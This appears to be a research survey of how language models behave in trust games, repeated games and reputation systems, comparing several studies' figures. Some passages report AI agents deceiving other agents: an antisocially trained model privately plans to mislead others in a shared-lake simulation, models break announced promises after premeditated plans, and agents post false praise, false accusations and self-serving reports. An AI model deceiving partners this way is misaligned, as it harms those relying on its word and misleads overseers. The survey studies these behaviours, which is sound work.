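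GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B had two separate peaks, while the more recent GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast predicted lower returns than people give. One GPT model's similarity to people evidently doesn't carry over to its successors. GPT-4.1's similarity may come from published results in its training data, because the prompt tells it to imagine that it is a behavioural economist, who would know that trustees return a little over a third. Johnson and Mislin pooled the averages of experiments, so the human distribution presumably shows how those averages differ, and individual trustees vary much more.

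Yan and colleagues then tested whether the prior predicts how much a model itself returns. GPT-4.1 played the trustee after seeing one past exchange. The researchers predicted its return by combining that exchange with one of three priors. The typical error, as a share of the money received, was 0.161 with a flat prior that treats every return share as equally likely, 0.127 with the human prior and 0.119 with GPT-4.1's own prior. For a trustee holding $18, those errors are $2.90, $2.29 and $2.14.

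The elicited prior predicted GPT-4.1's returns better than the human prior did, by about 14 cents. But it added little to what the exchange alone predicted, because its predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the returns, compared with 0.79 for the flat prior's. GPT-4.1 was also a poor model for this comparison, because its prior was the closest of the 20 to the human one. A test on GPT-5.2, whose prior is clearly lower, would better show whether a model that expects little from trustees also returns little.

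GPT-4.1 predicted that a trustee would return about 18 per cent to an investor described as neither kind nor competent, 20 per cent to one described as only competent, 35 per cent to one described as only kind, and 45 per cent to one described as both. An investor breaks even when the trustee returns a third, so the model predicted a gain for investors described as kind and a loss for the others.

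### Descriptions, records and devices

A model can also learn what to expect of others from its training documents. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about people who use AI assistants. One set of about 12,000 documents portrayed these users as mostly trying to help others, and a matching set portrayed them as mostly exploiting others. Kumar and colleagues call the resulting expectation a social prior. They call copies trained on the first set prosocial and copies trained on the second antisocial.

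All the copies then played the investor with $10. The prompt described the partner as a person, a regular user of an AI assistant, or an AI agent, but no partner played. In some versions, the model also saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the partner had returned either a generous amount or very little. In others, a random device with the same record decided the return, and whatever it did not return went to another participant. The table gives the average amounts sent.

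| Partner and record | Original model | Prosocial | Antisocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, reciprocal | $6.2 | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| Person, exploitative | $3.9 | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| User of an AI assistant, reciprocal | $6.0 | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device, reciprocal | $5.1 | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Random device, exploitative | $3.6 | $5.4 | $7.2 |

Every copy sent more to partners with a good record than to those with a bad one. The antisocial copies still trusted AI users much less than they trusted other people with the same record, as their training documents would suggest. They also sent almost nothing to a person who had exploited others, but sent $7.2 to a device that had returned equally little. The monetary prospects were the same in both cases, so the antisocial copies were avoiding exploitation by a person rather than a bad investment.

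That last contrast was less clear in a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B. Its antisocial copies sent $3.5 to the exploitative device and $1.5 to the exploitative person, but its prosocial copies sent $6.5 to the device.

Other amounts make little sense as judgments about a partner. Both kinds of Qwen copy sent nothing after three exploitative exchanges, but the prosocial copies sent $4.3 after ten, even though ten are stronger evidence against the partner. The original model sent $3.9 to a person with ten exploitative exchanges on record but $1.5 to a person with no record. The model may have been partly copying the investors in the record, since a longer record contains more examples of them sending money.

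### Expected return or generosity

Kumar and colleagues tried to separate expected profit from generosity by asking the model, in a separate query, how much it expected back if it sent the whole $10. For partners without a record, the original Qwen model expected $11.3 from a person, $10.6 from an AI user and $14.5 from an AI agent. By these estimates, sending the $10 would have been profitable in all three cases, but the model sent $1.5, $0.4 and $1.0 respectively.

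The antisocial copies expected to lose money on all three partners, with expected returns of $9.7, $7.0 and $8.8, but still sent $3.5, $3.0 and $5.3. They scored 1.7 out of 5 on a questionnaire about trust in people, compared with 4.0 for the original model. Training had lowered the model's trust as measured by its expectations and the questionnaire, but raised it as measured by the money sent, most clearly to AI users and AI agents. The increase for people may be due to chance, since results varied a good deal among the three antisocial copies.

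Part of this mismatch may come from the way Kumar and colleagues measured expectations. They gave the model five ranges of possible returns and averaged the midpoints, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If the ranges divide $0 to $30 evenly, a model that assigned them equal probabilities would have an expected return of $15. The original model's apparent optimism about AI agents could therefore just reflect uncertainty. But this doesn't explain why the antisocial copies sent more while expecting less, or why they sent an AI user with a good record less than half of what the prosocial copies did when both expected about $15 back. With OLMo, the prosocial copies sent a stranger $3.4 and the antisocial copies $1.1, although the antisocial copies expected slightly more in return.

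Comparing the trust game with the dictator game, where nothing can come back, helps separate trust from generosity, and the results differ by model. GPT-4 gave nearly as much in the dictator game, so most of what it sent in the trust game looks like generosity. The original Qwen model gave nothing in the dictator game, so the small amounts it sent as an investor would count entirely as trust. However, Kumar and colleagues used different prompts for the two games, which makes subtracting one amount from the other unreliable. The antisocial copies gave a person $3.0 on average, but the amount varied so much between copies that the true average could be close to zero.

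A model's written reasons do not settle the matter either. Xie and colleagues treated written beliefs and intentions as evidence that GPT-4 was not choosing amounts at random. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) gives an example from a six-round game in which the partner returned $5 after every transfer. The agent sent $3 in the second and third rounds, for a profit of $2 each time, then sent nothing in the last three while still describing the partner as trustworthy. It explained one of the zeros by saying that the game was nearly over and it had not yet tested the partner with a larger amount. A selfish investor might well stop before a known last round because it expected the partner to cheat, which is the opposite of what the agent wrote.

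Even a correct measure of generosity towards strangers might not identify a good partner. Kumar and colleagues also had five agents share a simulated lake that started with 100 tons of fish. The stock that remained each month doubled, up to 100 tons, so each agent could sustainably take ten tons a month. All five groups made up only of original Qwen models lasted the full 12 months. When an antisocial copy replaced one of the five models, none of 15 groups lasted the year. The antisocial copy took an average of 23 tons in the first month, and in every run its private notes included a plan to mislead the others. All the models had been trained further to reduce formatting errors, so they were not exactly the ones that had played the trust game. But the antisocial copies came from the same antisocial training as those that had sent strangers more money than the original model did.

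## Repetition, memory and agreements between models

Repetition can sustain cooperation only if players respond to what their partners do. The chatbots that Ou and colleagues tested in the trust game barely responded to their partners' choices. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once.

### Ten rounds with a known end

Later work on repeated play usually starts from the experiment in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). Five models (GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) played 1,224 two-player games with one another, each lasting ten rounds. The journal received the paper in December 2023, so all five models are now about three years old or more.

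In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points a round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. A lone defector earned 10 and its partner nothing. The models were told there would be ten rounds, so selfish players would have defected throughout. But GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds, both with a copy of itself and with a program that always cooperated. With the program, it earned 80 of a possible 100 points.

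Akata and colleagues also paired the models with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every round after that. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in the other nine. If it had gone back to cooperating, it would have earned 72 points instead of 90, but the two players together would have earned 154 instead of 100. Refusing to forgive earned GPT-4 more points only because the program never retaliated.

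Changing the option labels, the currency or the cover story had little effect, but information about the partner mattered. When the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again, so its apparent grudge depended partly on what it had been told. When the prompt described exactly what the program would do, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, exploiting a partner whose cooperation was guaranteed.

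GPT-4 was worse at taking turns. In a game where both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one, people often alternate. Against a program that alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own preferred option, so the two matched only half the time. It coordinated better, including with human players, when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

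### Recent models in a single round

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested newer models and compared several ways of getting them to cooperate. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. Reasoning here means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The models played four games:

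- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector earns 3 and its partner nothing.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each claim between 2 and 5 points. Equal claims are paid in full. Otherwise the lower claimant gets its claim plus 2, and the other gets that same lower claim minus 2.
- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep or contribute 1 point. The contributions grow by half, and all three share the result equally.
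- **Trust game.** The investor has already entrusted $1 to the trustee and decides whether to add another $4. The trustee's business multiplies the investment by four, and the trustee either splits the proceeds equally or keeps them. Neither player sees the other's choice first.

If the investor adds the $4, the trustee has $20 to split or keep. If the investor holds the $4 back, it ends up with $6 if the trustee splits and $4 if the trustee keeps everything. The trustee always earns more by keeping the money. The investor should add the $4 only if it thinks the trustee is more likely than not to split.

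When they played only once, the recent models defected in all four games, and most of the models did so every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed only about a fifth of the time. Some of this cooperation was probably poor play rather than generosity. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o correctly worked out that one action was always better but then chose at random to remain unpredictable.

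These results look very different from GPT-4's generosity in Xie and colleagues' experiment. But the *CoopEval* prompt told every model to maximise its own points, whereas Xie and colleagues' characters were free not to. Defection in *CoopEval* shows that recent models can carry out a selfish instruction competently, but it is little evidence of how they would treat a partner if they weren't given one.

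### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways and proved that each change can make cooperation an equilibrium for selfish players. In repeated play, this holds if the record is long enough and the chance of another round is high enough.

Under *repetition*, the same players have an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round, and each sees the last three rounds. A trustee needs a discount factor of at least 0.625 to prefer sharing, so an 80 per cent chance of meeting again is enough.

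Under *reputation*, each player gets a new partner every round and sees what that partner did in its last three rounds. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved towards others.

Under *mediation*, players may let a mediator decide for them, using a rule everyone knows. For example, the mediator could invest and share if both players delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the investor delegates, a trustee who doesn't delegate gets $4 instead of $10, so it does better by delegating.

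Under a *contract*, the players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a trustee who keeps all $20 must pay the investor $11, it ends up with $9, so it does better by sharing and taking $10.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for the separate games are calculated from the average payoffs.

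| Rules | Trust game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Repetition | 89 | 77 | 33 | 36 | 59 |
| Reputation | 67 | 41 | 17 | 4 | 32 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 43 | 36 | 10 | 2 | 23 |
| Mediation | 81 | 83 | 47 | 67 | 70 |
| Contract | 78 | 84 | 88 | 71 | 80 |

Contracts worked best on average, mainly because of the public goods game. Repetition did poorly there, probably because players could not single out a free rider, whereas a contract can fine one.

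In the trust game, repetition scored higher than contracts. However, the trust column measures only what investors did. The two players' payoffs add up to $20 if the investor invests the $4 and $8 if it doesn't, whatever the trustee chooses. A score of 89 therefore means that investors invested in 89 per cent of rounds, with later rounds counting for less. Trustees who kept everything would not have lowered the score directly. Trustees probably did share fairly often, since investors could see the last three rounds and would have had good reason to stop investing if they didn't, but we can't confirm this from the score.

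The models also had difficulty writing contracts for the trust game. Claude's proposals made cooperation stable 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 67 per cent for the other models' proposals. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator, even when a good one was available.

Contracts and mediators work because something outside the game enforces them. An investor doesn't need to trust a trustee who would owe $11 for keeping the money. Repeated games have no such enforcement, so high investment in them is better evidence that these models can rely on each other.

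Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common, but no model learned. When games were repeated, the average gain rose from 59 to 99 per cent of the maximum. In single-round games, it fell from 7 to 2 per cent. This suggests that, when games are repeated, switching to the highest-earning model will not lead a user to a defector.

### When the partner changes every round

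The average fell from 59 per cent under repetition to 32 per cent when partners changed, although the models could see their new partners' records. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with a 2001 human experiment, which suggested that people give more when reciprocity is indirect than when it is direct.

The models punished bad records, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. They did not clearly reward good records, since they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. This comparison is imperfect because only players in their first round lack a record, and cooperation may have declined over time regardless of partners' records.

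The average fell from 32 to 23 per cent when players were also shown how a partner's earlier partners had behaved, although this information should help them tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. The models also did worse when another round was more likely, so they were not weighing future rounds as the theory assumes. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record, they achieved 54 per cent of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70 per cent, but only 32 per cent when it was 90 per cent.

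### Longer memories

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a longer record of past rounds often reduces cooperation between language models. In theory, it should not make cooperation harder to sustain, because players can ignore the older part. The researchers tested seven openly available models, none close to the strongest today, on the same four kinds of game. Copies of one model played together for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers told the copies to aim for the highest long-term reward and gave the probability of another round as 99 per cent. They varied the number of past rounds each copy could see from 0 to 80, and ran each combination three times.

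The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in the trust game when the models reasoned in writing before each choice.

| Model | No past rounds | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 51 | 32 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 29 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 93 | 58 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 51 | 33 | 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 2 | 45 | 21 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 | 38 | 39 | 35 |
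| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5 | 98 | 90 | 98 |

Without any memory, the models nearly always defected, as selfish players would. Remembering two rounds was enough to make them cooperate a good deal. With 80 rounds, five of the seven models cooperated at most 10 per cent of the time.

Liu and colleagues count 18 of their 28 combinations of model and game as affected. Some of these changes are small, such as Mistral's three-point fall in the trust game. The effect also depends heavily on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated in nearly every round, however many past rounds they could see. *CoopEval* also found no clear effect of memory on repeated play in that game, but it compared only two, three and four rounds.

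Liu and colleagues suggest that a long record reduces cooperation because it keeps old defections in the prompt. If one player defects and the other retaliates, both moves stay there for the next 80 rounds. They tested this in the trust game by replacing 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The prompt stayed the same length, and cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the length of the record does not drive the decline. The test does not show that the models were punishing past betrayals, though, because a model that merely continued the pattern in its prompt would also cooperate more.

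In another test, one player could see two past rounds and its partner could see 80. The player with the longer memory cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout. Both players were in the same game, so this is good evidence that the record affects the player who reads it.

A developer could respond by showing agents less of the history of play. But a trustee could then cheat and soon regain its reputation, as it can when a public record shows only its latest move. Games between copies of the same model are a poor test of this risk.

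Liu and colleagues also retrained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all taken from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 35 to 100 per cent in the trust game and from 17 to 96 per cent in the traveler's dilemma. They chose the examples for their reasoning, regardless of the final action, but 98 per cent ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to think ahead or just to cooperate. Testing it against a partner who cheats would help to distinguish the two, because a model that thinks ahead should stop investing.

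### Announcements and broken promises

If agents can talk, they can promise to cooperate. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick keep such promises when nothing enforces them. Five agents played ten rounds of each of six games. None was a trust game, but they included the public goods game and the diner's dilemma. In the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, so each diner is tempted to order the expensive dish. Everyone earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one.

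In each round, the agents wrote private plans, then announced in turn what they would do, and finally chose their actions after seeing all the announcements. Each agent then rated its trust in every other agent from 1 to 5, and saw those ratings again before making its next plan.

How often a model broke its word depended on the game. In groups made up of a single model, GPT-5.2 broke its word 97 per cent of the time in the diner's dilemma and 15 per cent of the time in a game where the reward depends on the group's lowest effort. Claude never did so in the lowest-effort game, but did 62 per cent of the time in a game where somebody has to volunteer to take a loss. Llama's rate ranged from 10 to 99 per cent.

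Where models broke their word most often, more than 90 per cent of the broken announcements followed a private written plan to break them. Shi and colleagues call this premeditation, but caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5 per cent of its broken announcements.

Breaking a promise did not always harm the group. In the diner's dilemma, groups of Llama agents and groups of GPT agents broke their word about equally often. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and they earned 2.99 points each, close to the maximum for a group. The GPT agents did the reverse and earned 2.00.

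The trust scores broadly followed the agents' honesty. A score of 5 meant that an agent reliably did what it announced, so an honest defector could earn it. In the public goods game, Claude's average trust in the other Claude agents rose from 1.00 to 4.19 as they stopped breaking their announcements. In the diner's dilemma, trust between GPT agents stayed at about 1.0 to 1.2. When Claude and GPT agents played that game together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90 per cent of the time. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish. Trust rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although they still ordered the same food and earned 2.00 each. Someone monitoring these scores could easily mistake predictable defection for cooperation.

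A single Llama agent did badly among other models. It earned 0.82 points a round among four GPT agents, who earned 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and persisted through ten rounds of losses and ratings. Shi and colleagues think Llama ordered the cheap dish because the others had announced that they would, and it took those announcements as commitments. But Llama agents also ordered the cheap dish in their own groups, where the announcements were usually for the expensive one. A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever anyone announces.

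### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Piedrahita and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. Liu and colleagues cite this result and a similar one by Li and Shirado, and describe the models' behaviour as individually rational but socially harmful. The opposing view is that reasoning models follow incentives, choosing to cooperate or defect according to which benefits them more. The *CoopEval* results are often consistent with this view, and the models tested there mostly gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating. Piedrahita also co-wrote *CoopEval*, so researchers are not split into two fixed groups on this question.

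Tewolde and colleagues argue that reasoning is not the only cause of defection, because Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning and Qwen3-30B also defected in single rounds. Qwen is weak evidence for this because, although its developers don't class it as a reasoning model, its prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The only real comparison is between the two versions of Gemini, which earned about the same. Under repetition, Gemini earned 63 per cent of the possible gain with reasoning and 65 per cent without; under mediation, it earned 87 and 85 per cent. Both versions were also instructed to maximise their own points, so if reasoning makes a model more selfish by default, this experiment is unlikely to detect it.

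Liu and colleagues provide a better test, because they ran the same seven models with and without written reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma with no memory, four models always cooperated when they answered directly, and another nearly always did. With reasoning, the seven models' cooperation rates ranged from 3 to 82 per cent. When the models could see at least one past round, five of the seven almost always cooperated, with or without reasoning. Reasoning made the models' cooperation depend on whether a partner could respond to it, as the incentive view predicts.

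The trust game is harder to reconcile with that view. Cooperation is worth as much to players who can see 80 rounds as to players who can see two. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 7 per cent of the time when it reasoned. It earned much less when it reasoned, so it was not following its incentives.

Liu and colleagues picked that example because it was the game in which reasoning hurt the model most. Elsewhere reasoning helped. In the trust game, mutual defection earns 4 points a round and mutual cooperation earns 10. With 80 rounds visible, Gemma-3-12B earned 6.3 with reasoning and 4.1 without it, and GPT-OSS-120B earned 6.0 with reasoning and 4.4 without it. These results don't all fit the claim that reasoning makes models selfish, or the claim that it makes them follow incentives.

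Researchers could distinguish between the two claims more directly with a public goods game that varies the multiplier and includes no instruction to be selfish. With three players and a multiplier of 1.5, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor. With a multiplier of 4, it returns $1.33, so even a selfish player should contribute everything. A reasoning model that follows incentives would keep its money at the lower multiplier and contribute it at the higher one, while a model that reasoning had made averse to contributing would keep its money at both.

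## Play when other players can see the record

A public record gives even a selfish player a reason to behave well, because future partners can avoid players that have cheated. A trustee that returns the money only when there is a record may want to look honest, or it may just want the next investment.

Under the reputation rules that Tewolde and colleagues tested, every player read its partner's record while adding to its own, so the results don't separate the effect of being on record from the effect of reading a partner's record. To isolate the effect of being on record, researchers have to change only what happens to the agent's own moves.

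### The same choice, recorded or anonymous

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a visible record in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the other player earned nothing. The prompt showed the agent a stranger's recent moves and public score, which ran from −5 to +5 and counted +1 for each cooperative move and −1 for each defection. In half of the 1,000 test trials, the prompt added that the agent's own choice would be recorded for future opponents to see and would change its own score by the same rule. In the other half, the prompt described the choice as anonymous.

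The observability effect is the difference between the two rates of cooperation:

E = (cooperation rate when the choice is public) − (cooperation rate when it is private).

An agent that cooperated in 60 per cent of public trials and 50 per cent of private ones would have an effect of 0.10. The effect was 0.116 for a group of three reasoning models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). It was 0.039 for two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which do not reason at length before answering. All five are small open models, much weaker than today's strongest models.

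Jung and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures. If each figure comes from 1,000 trials, chance could produce a difference of about 0.05, and the instruction-tuned models may not have reacted at all. At some opponent scores, they cooperated more in private. The reasoning models' effect is probably real, since they cooperated more in public at most scores. But Jung and colleagues report the effect only for the group, so most of it could come from one model.

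The opponent's record mattered much more than the agent's own. The reasoning models' cooperation rate was 0.532 higher against opponents with scores of +3 or more than against opponents with scores of −3 or less, and the instruction-tuned models' rate was 0.372 higher. The models seem to have treated strangers the way those strangers had treated others. A selfish player has no reason to do this in a single anonymous round. Defecting gains it 1 point against a defector and 2 against a cooperator, so it has more reason to defect against an opponent with a good record.

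If future opponents behaved like these reasoning models, a selfish player that cooperated after the public notice would need two to five rounds to recover the 1 or 2 points it gave up. Cooperating instead of defecting leaves its score 2 points higher, which would make each later opponent about 13 percentage points more likely to cooperate. An opponent's cooperation is worth 3 or 4 points, so the better score would earn about half a point per round. The prompt included a promise of future opponents but not their number, and none ever appeared. An effect of 0.116 could therefore come from a selfish model that treated the notice as only partly credible, or from a model that gave slight weight to its image.

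The wording of the notice may also explain part of the effect. A model that added the reputation points to its payoff would get 4 points against a cooperator whether it cooperated or defected. Against a defector, it would get 1 point for cooperating and nothing for defecting. Cooperation would then be at least as good as defection, even with no future opponents. The +1 is also a hint that the experimenter approves of cooperation.

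The rule for scoring matters too. Jung and colleagues used image scoring, under which cooperation is good and defection is bad, whoever the partner is. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) compares it with three other rules:

- **Simple standing.** Only defection against a player in good standing is bad.
- **Shunning.** Only cooperation with a player in good standing is good.
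- **Stern judging.** It is good to cooperate with players in good standing and to defect against those in bad standing.

Under stern judging, a public record would give an agent a reason to defect against an opponent with a score of −5. The observability effect, averaged over all opponents, could then be close to zero even for an agent that cared a great deal about its record.

Jung and colleagues describe the reasoning models as short-sighted maximisers of their own payoff. This description fits some of the models' written reasoning in repeated games, where Qwen3-8B calculated the best move for one round and ignored the rest. When reminded that the best move now might not give the highest total, it distinguished more sharply between generous and exploitative partners. The description fits the single-round results less well, because the reasoning models still cooperated 60 per cent of the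 time when they knew nothing about the opponent and the choice was anonymous, although the trial set included only ten cases of this kind. Adding the same reminder to the public and private trials would be a useful test, because a model that had been overlooking its future reputation should then show a larger observability effect.

### Gossip with consequences

Zhu and colleagues tested language models in games where later partners actually read what others had written. In their donation game, a donor who gives loses 1 point and the recipient gains 5. Nine agents running on the same model played 36 rounds, and no pair met twice. The prompt described every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and the game as continuing indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.99. In the version with gossip, the recipient posted a message about the donor after the donor's decision, in one of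 five tones from praise to harsh criticism. All the agents could read it from then on.

Zhu and colleagues ran eight models five times each. The table shows how often donors gave, in per cent. In the last two columns, the researchers kept the gossip but removed the selfish reason to give, either by announcing the last round or by lowering the discount factor to 0.1. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the discount factor is at least 0.2.

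| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, discount factor 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |

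Gossip made all eight models cooperate more, often taking them from never cooperating to nearly always doing so. The averages are less reliable for Qwen, Gemini and Kimi, whose standard errors are between 16 and 24 points. Qwen's runs must have differed widely, with some ending in almost full cooperation and others in very little. Such a spread is expected in a game where universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria.

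The last two columns reveal more about motive. Other agents could still read every message, so a donor could look generous to the same audience as before, but DeepSeek in reasoning mode, Qwen and o4-mini nearly stopped giving. When Zhu and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.5, DeepSeek gave 80 per cent of the time and o4-mini 97 per cent. For these two models, at least, the record mattered because of what it would earn them.

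GPT-4o mini gave almost every time there was gossip, whether or not it had a selfish reason to. Gossip also raised its cooperation from 23 to 84 per cent in a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and ten announced rounds. This could be concern for its image, but self-interest could also explain it. If the other agents reward a good reputation until shortly before the end, even a selfish agent gains by keeping one until then. Its choices in the last round would be better evidence, since nobody can reward it afterwards, but averages over the whole game hide them.

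These results don't show how the models would treat an audience without being told what to aim for. Zhu and colleagues told every agent that only its own payoff counted, so a model that ignored its image when it had nothing to gain was following instructions. In the main tests, the prompt also explained how to look for an equilibrium. Removing that explanation made little difference to DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini, which then gave every time.

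Zhu and colleagues favour the view that reasoning models follow incentives. The donation game results support this fairly well, although the reasoning group includes the "Instruct" versions of Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B. The results from their simulated market are more mixed. A seller earns 1 point more by supplying low quality, whatever the buyer does, and without public reviews nobody else finds out. Yet o4-mini supplied high quality 82 per cent of the time without reviews and 83 per cent with them. DeepSeek in reasoning mode behaved more as predicted, supplying high quality 11 per cent of the time without reviews and 99 per cent with them.

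### Gossip in the trust game

Zhu and colleagues also ran a trust game with the usual tripling, in which agents changed partners every round and carried their winnings forward. In the version with gossip, the investor and the trustee each posted a message about the other. The table shows the average percentage of its money that an investor sent and of the tripled sum that a trustee returned.

| Model | Sent, no gossip | Sent, gossip | Returned, no gossip | Returned, gossip |
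|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 20 | 42 | 13 | 45 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39 | 47 | 67 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19 | 24 | 27 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 70 | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 32 | 0 | 25 |

DeepSeek responded strongly in both modes. In chat mode, its trustees went from returning 13 per cent to returning 45 per cent, where an investor needs a third to break even. Kimi's trustees have a return of zero although they never received anything, so rounds without an investment apparently count as zero returns. This may also have lowered the average for o4-mini, which looks too low to reward investors.

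Gossip had less effect here than in the donation game. With gossip, Kimi gave 73 per cent of the time in the donation game but never invested in this one, and o4-mini almost always gave but invested only about a third of its money. This may be because reputations are harder to start. A donor can earn a good reputation in the first round by giving, but a trustee can't earn one until an investor sends it money, and an investor who waits for good reports first may wait forever. The comparison between games is only rough because results varied a lot between runs, with standard errors of 14 to 19 points on the amounts sent by four of the models.

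### False praise and false accusations

Gossip supports cooperation only if the agents can rely on it. To test this, Zhu and colleagues added to the donation game an agent that always defected and never posted anything. The other agents gave it less and less as it met more of them and their complaints accumulated. This is the easiest case, since every report about the defector agreed.

They then added two attackers who colluded to live off everyone else's donations. Both always defected, praised each other in public and falsely accused the ordinary agents of bad behaviour. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers.

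An agent in this game remembers what it did, so if it gave and the recipient reports a defection, it knows the report is false and can discount that recipient's other messages. Agents that haven't yet met the attackers have to decide whom to believe. This was fairly easy here because every ordinary agent that met an attacker as a recipient could report the same thing. A pair that cooperated with most agents and cheated a few would be harder to expose, but the experiment does not cover that case.

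Agents also made false reports when there were no attackers. In one exchange, Gemini praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just defected. In another, Qwen strongly condemned a donor for defecting when the donor had given. Neither false report had an obvious benefit for the agent that made it, so both may have been mistakes.

Cooperation suffered more when donors could post a report on their own behaviour alongside the recipient's. DeepSeek in reasoning mode still gave every time and o4-mini gave 94 per cent of the time, and both almost always told the truth. But Llama's giving fell from 94 to 15 per cent, Kimi's from 73 to 22 and Qwen's from 69 to zero. Llama's reports were true 15 per cent of the time, exactly as often as it gave, which is consistent with it always claiming to have given. Zhu and colleagues count this experiment as evidence of robustness because most models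 still cooperated, but in Llama, Kimi and Qwen, letting donors report removed most or all of the cooperation that gossip had produced. This fits Pei's theoretical result that cooperation is harder to sustain when players control their own records.

Zhu and colleagues also claim that gossip in ordinary language works better than a bare signal of 1 or 0, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When the agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning, four models gave less often than with full messages, but each drop was about the size of its margin of error. The other four models did as well or slightly better. It clearly mattered that the agents agreed on what the signal meant. o4-mini gave 99 per cent of the time when the meaning was known and 20 per cent when there was no agreed meaning. One of its donors reasoned that nobody could reward it for a signal that nobody knew how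 to read.

### Punishing on the record

A record can also show how a player treats people who behave badly. In an experiment that Jordan and colleagues published in 2016, strangers placed more trust in people who had paid to punish someone else's selfishness. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeated the experiment with agents running on GPT-4o, each playing a character with its own job, background and personality.

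The simulation consists of two trust games. In the first, an agent watches a program-controlled investor keep its whole $10. The agent can then pay $2 to punish the investor by taking away $6. In the second game, the agent is the trustee of a new investor, who knows whether the agent punished the first one. The table compares the agents with the people in the original experiment. Its figures are percentages of the money each player could have sent or returned.

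| | People | GPT-4o agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to trustees who had punished | 62 | 50 |
| Sent to trustees who had not | 45 | 41 |
| Returned by trustees who had punished | 45 | 55 |
| Returned by trustees who had not | 37 | 45 |

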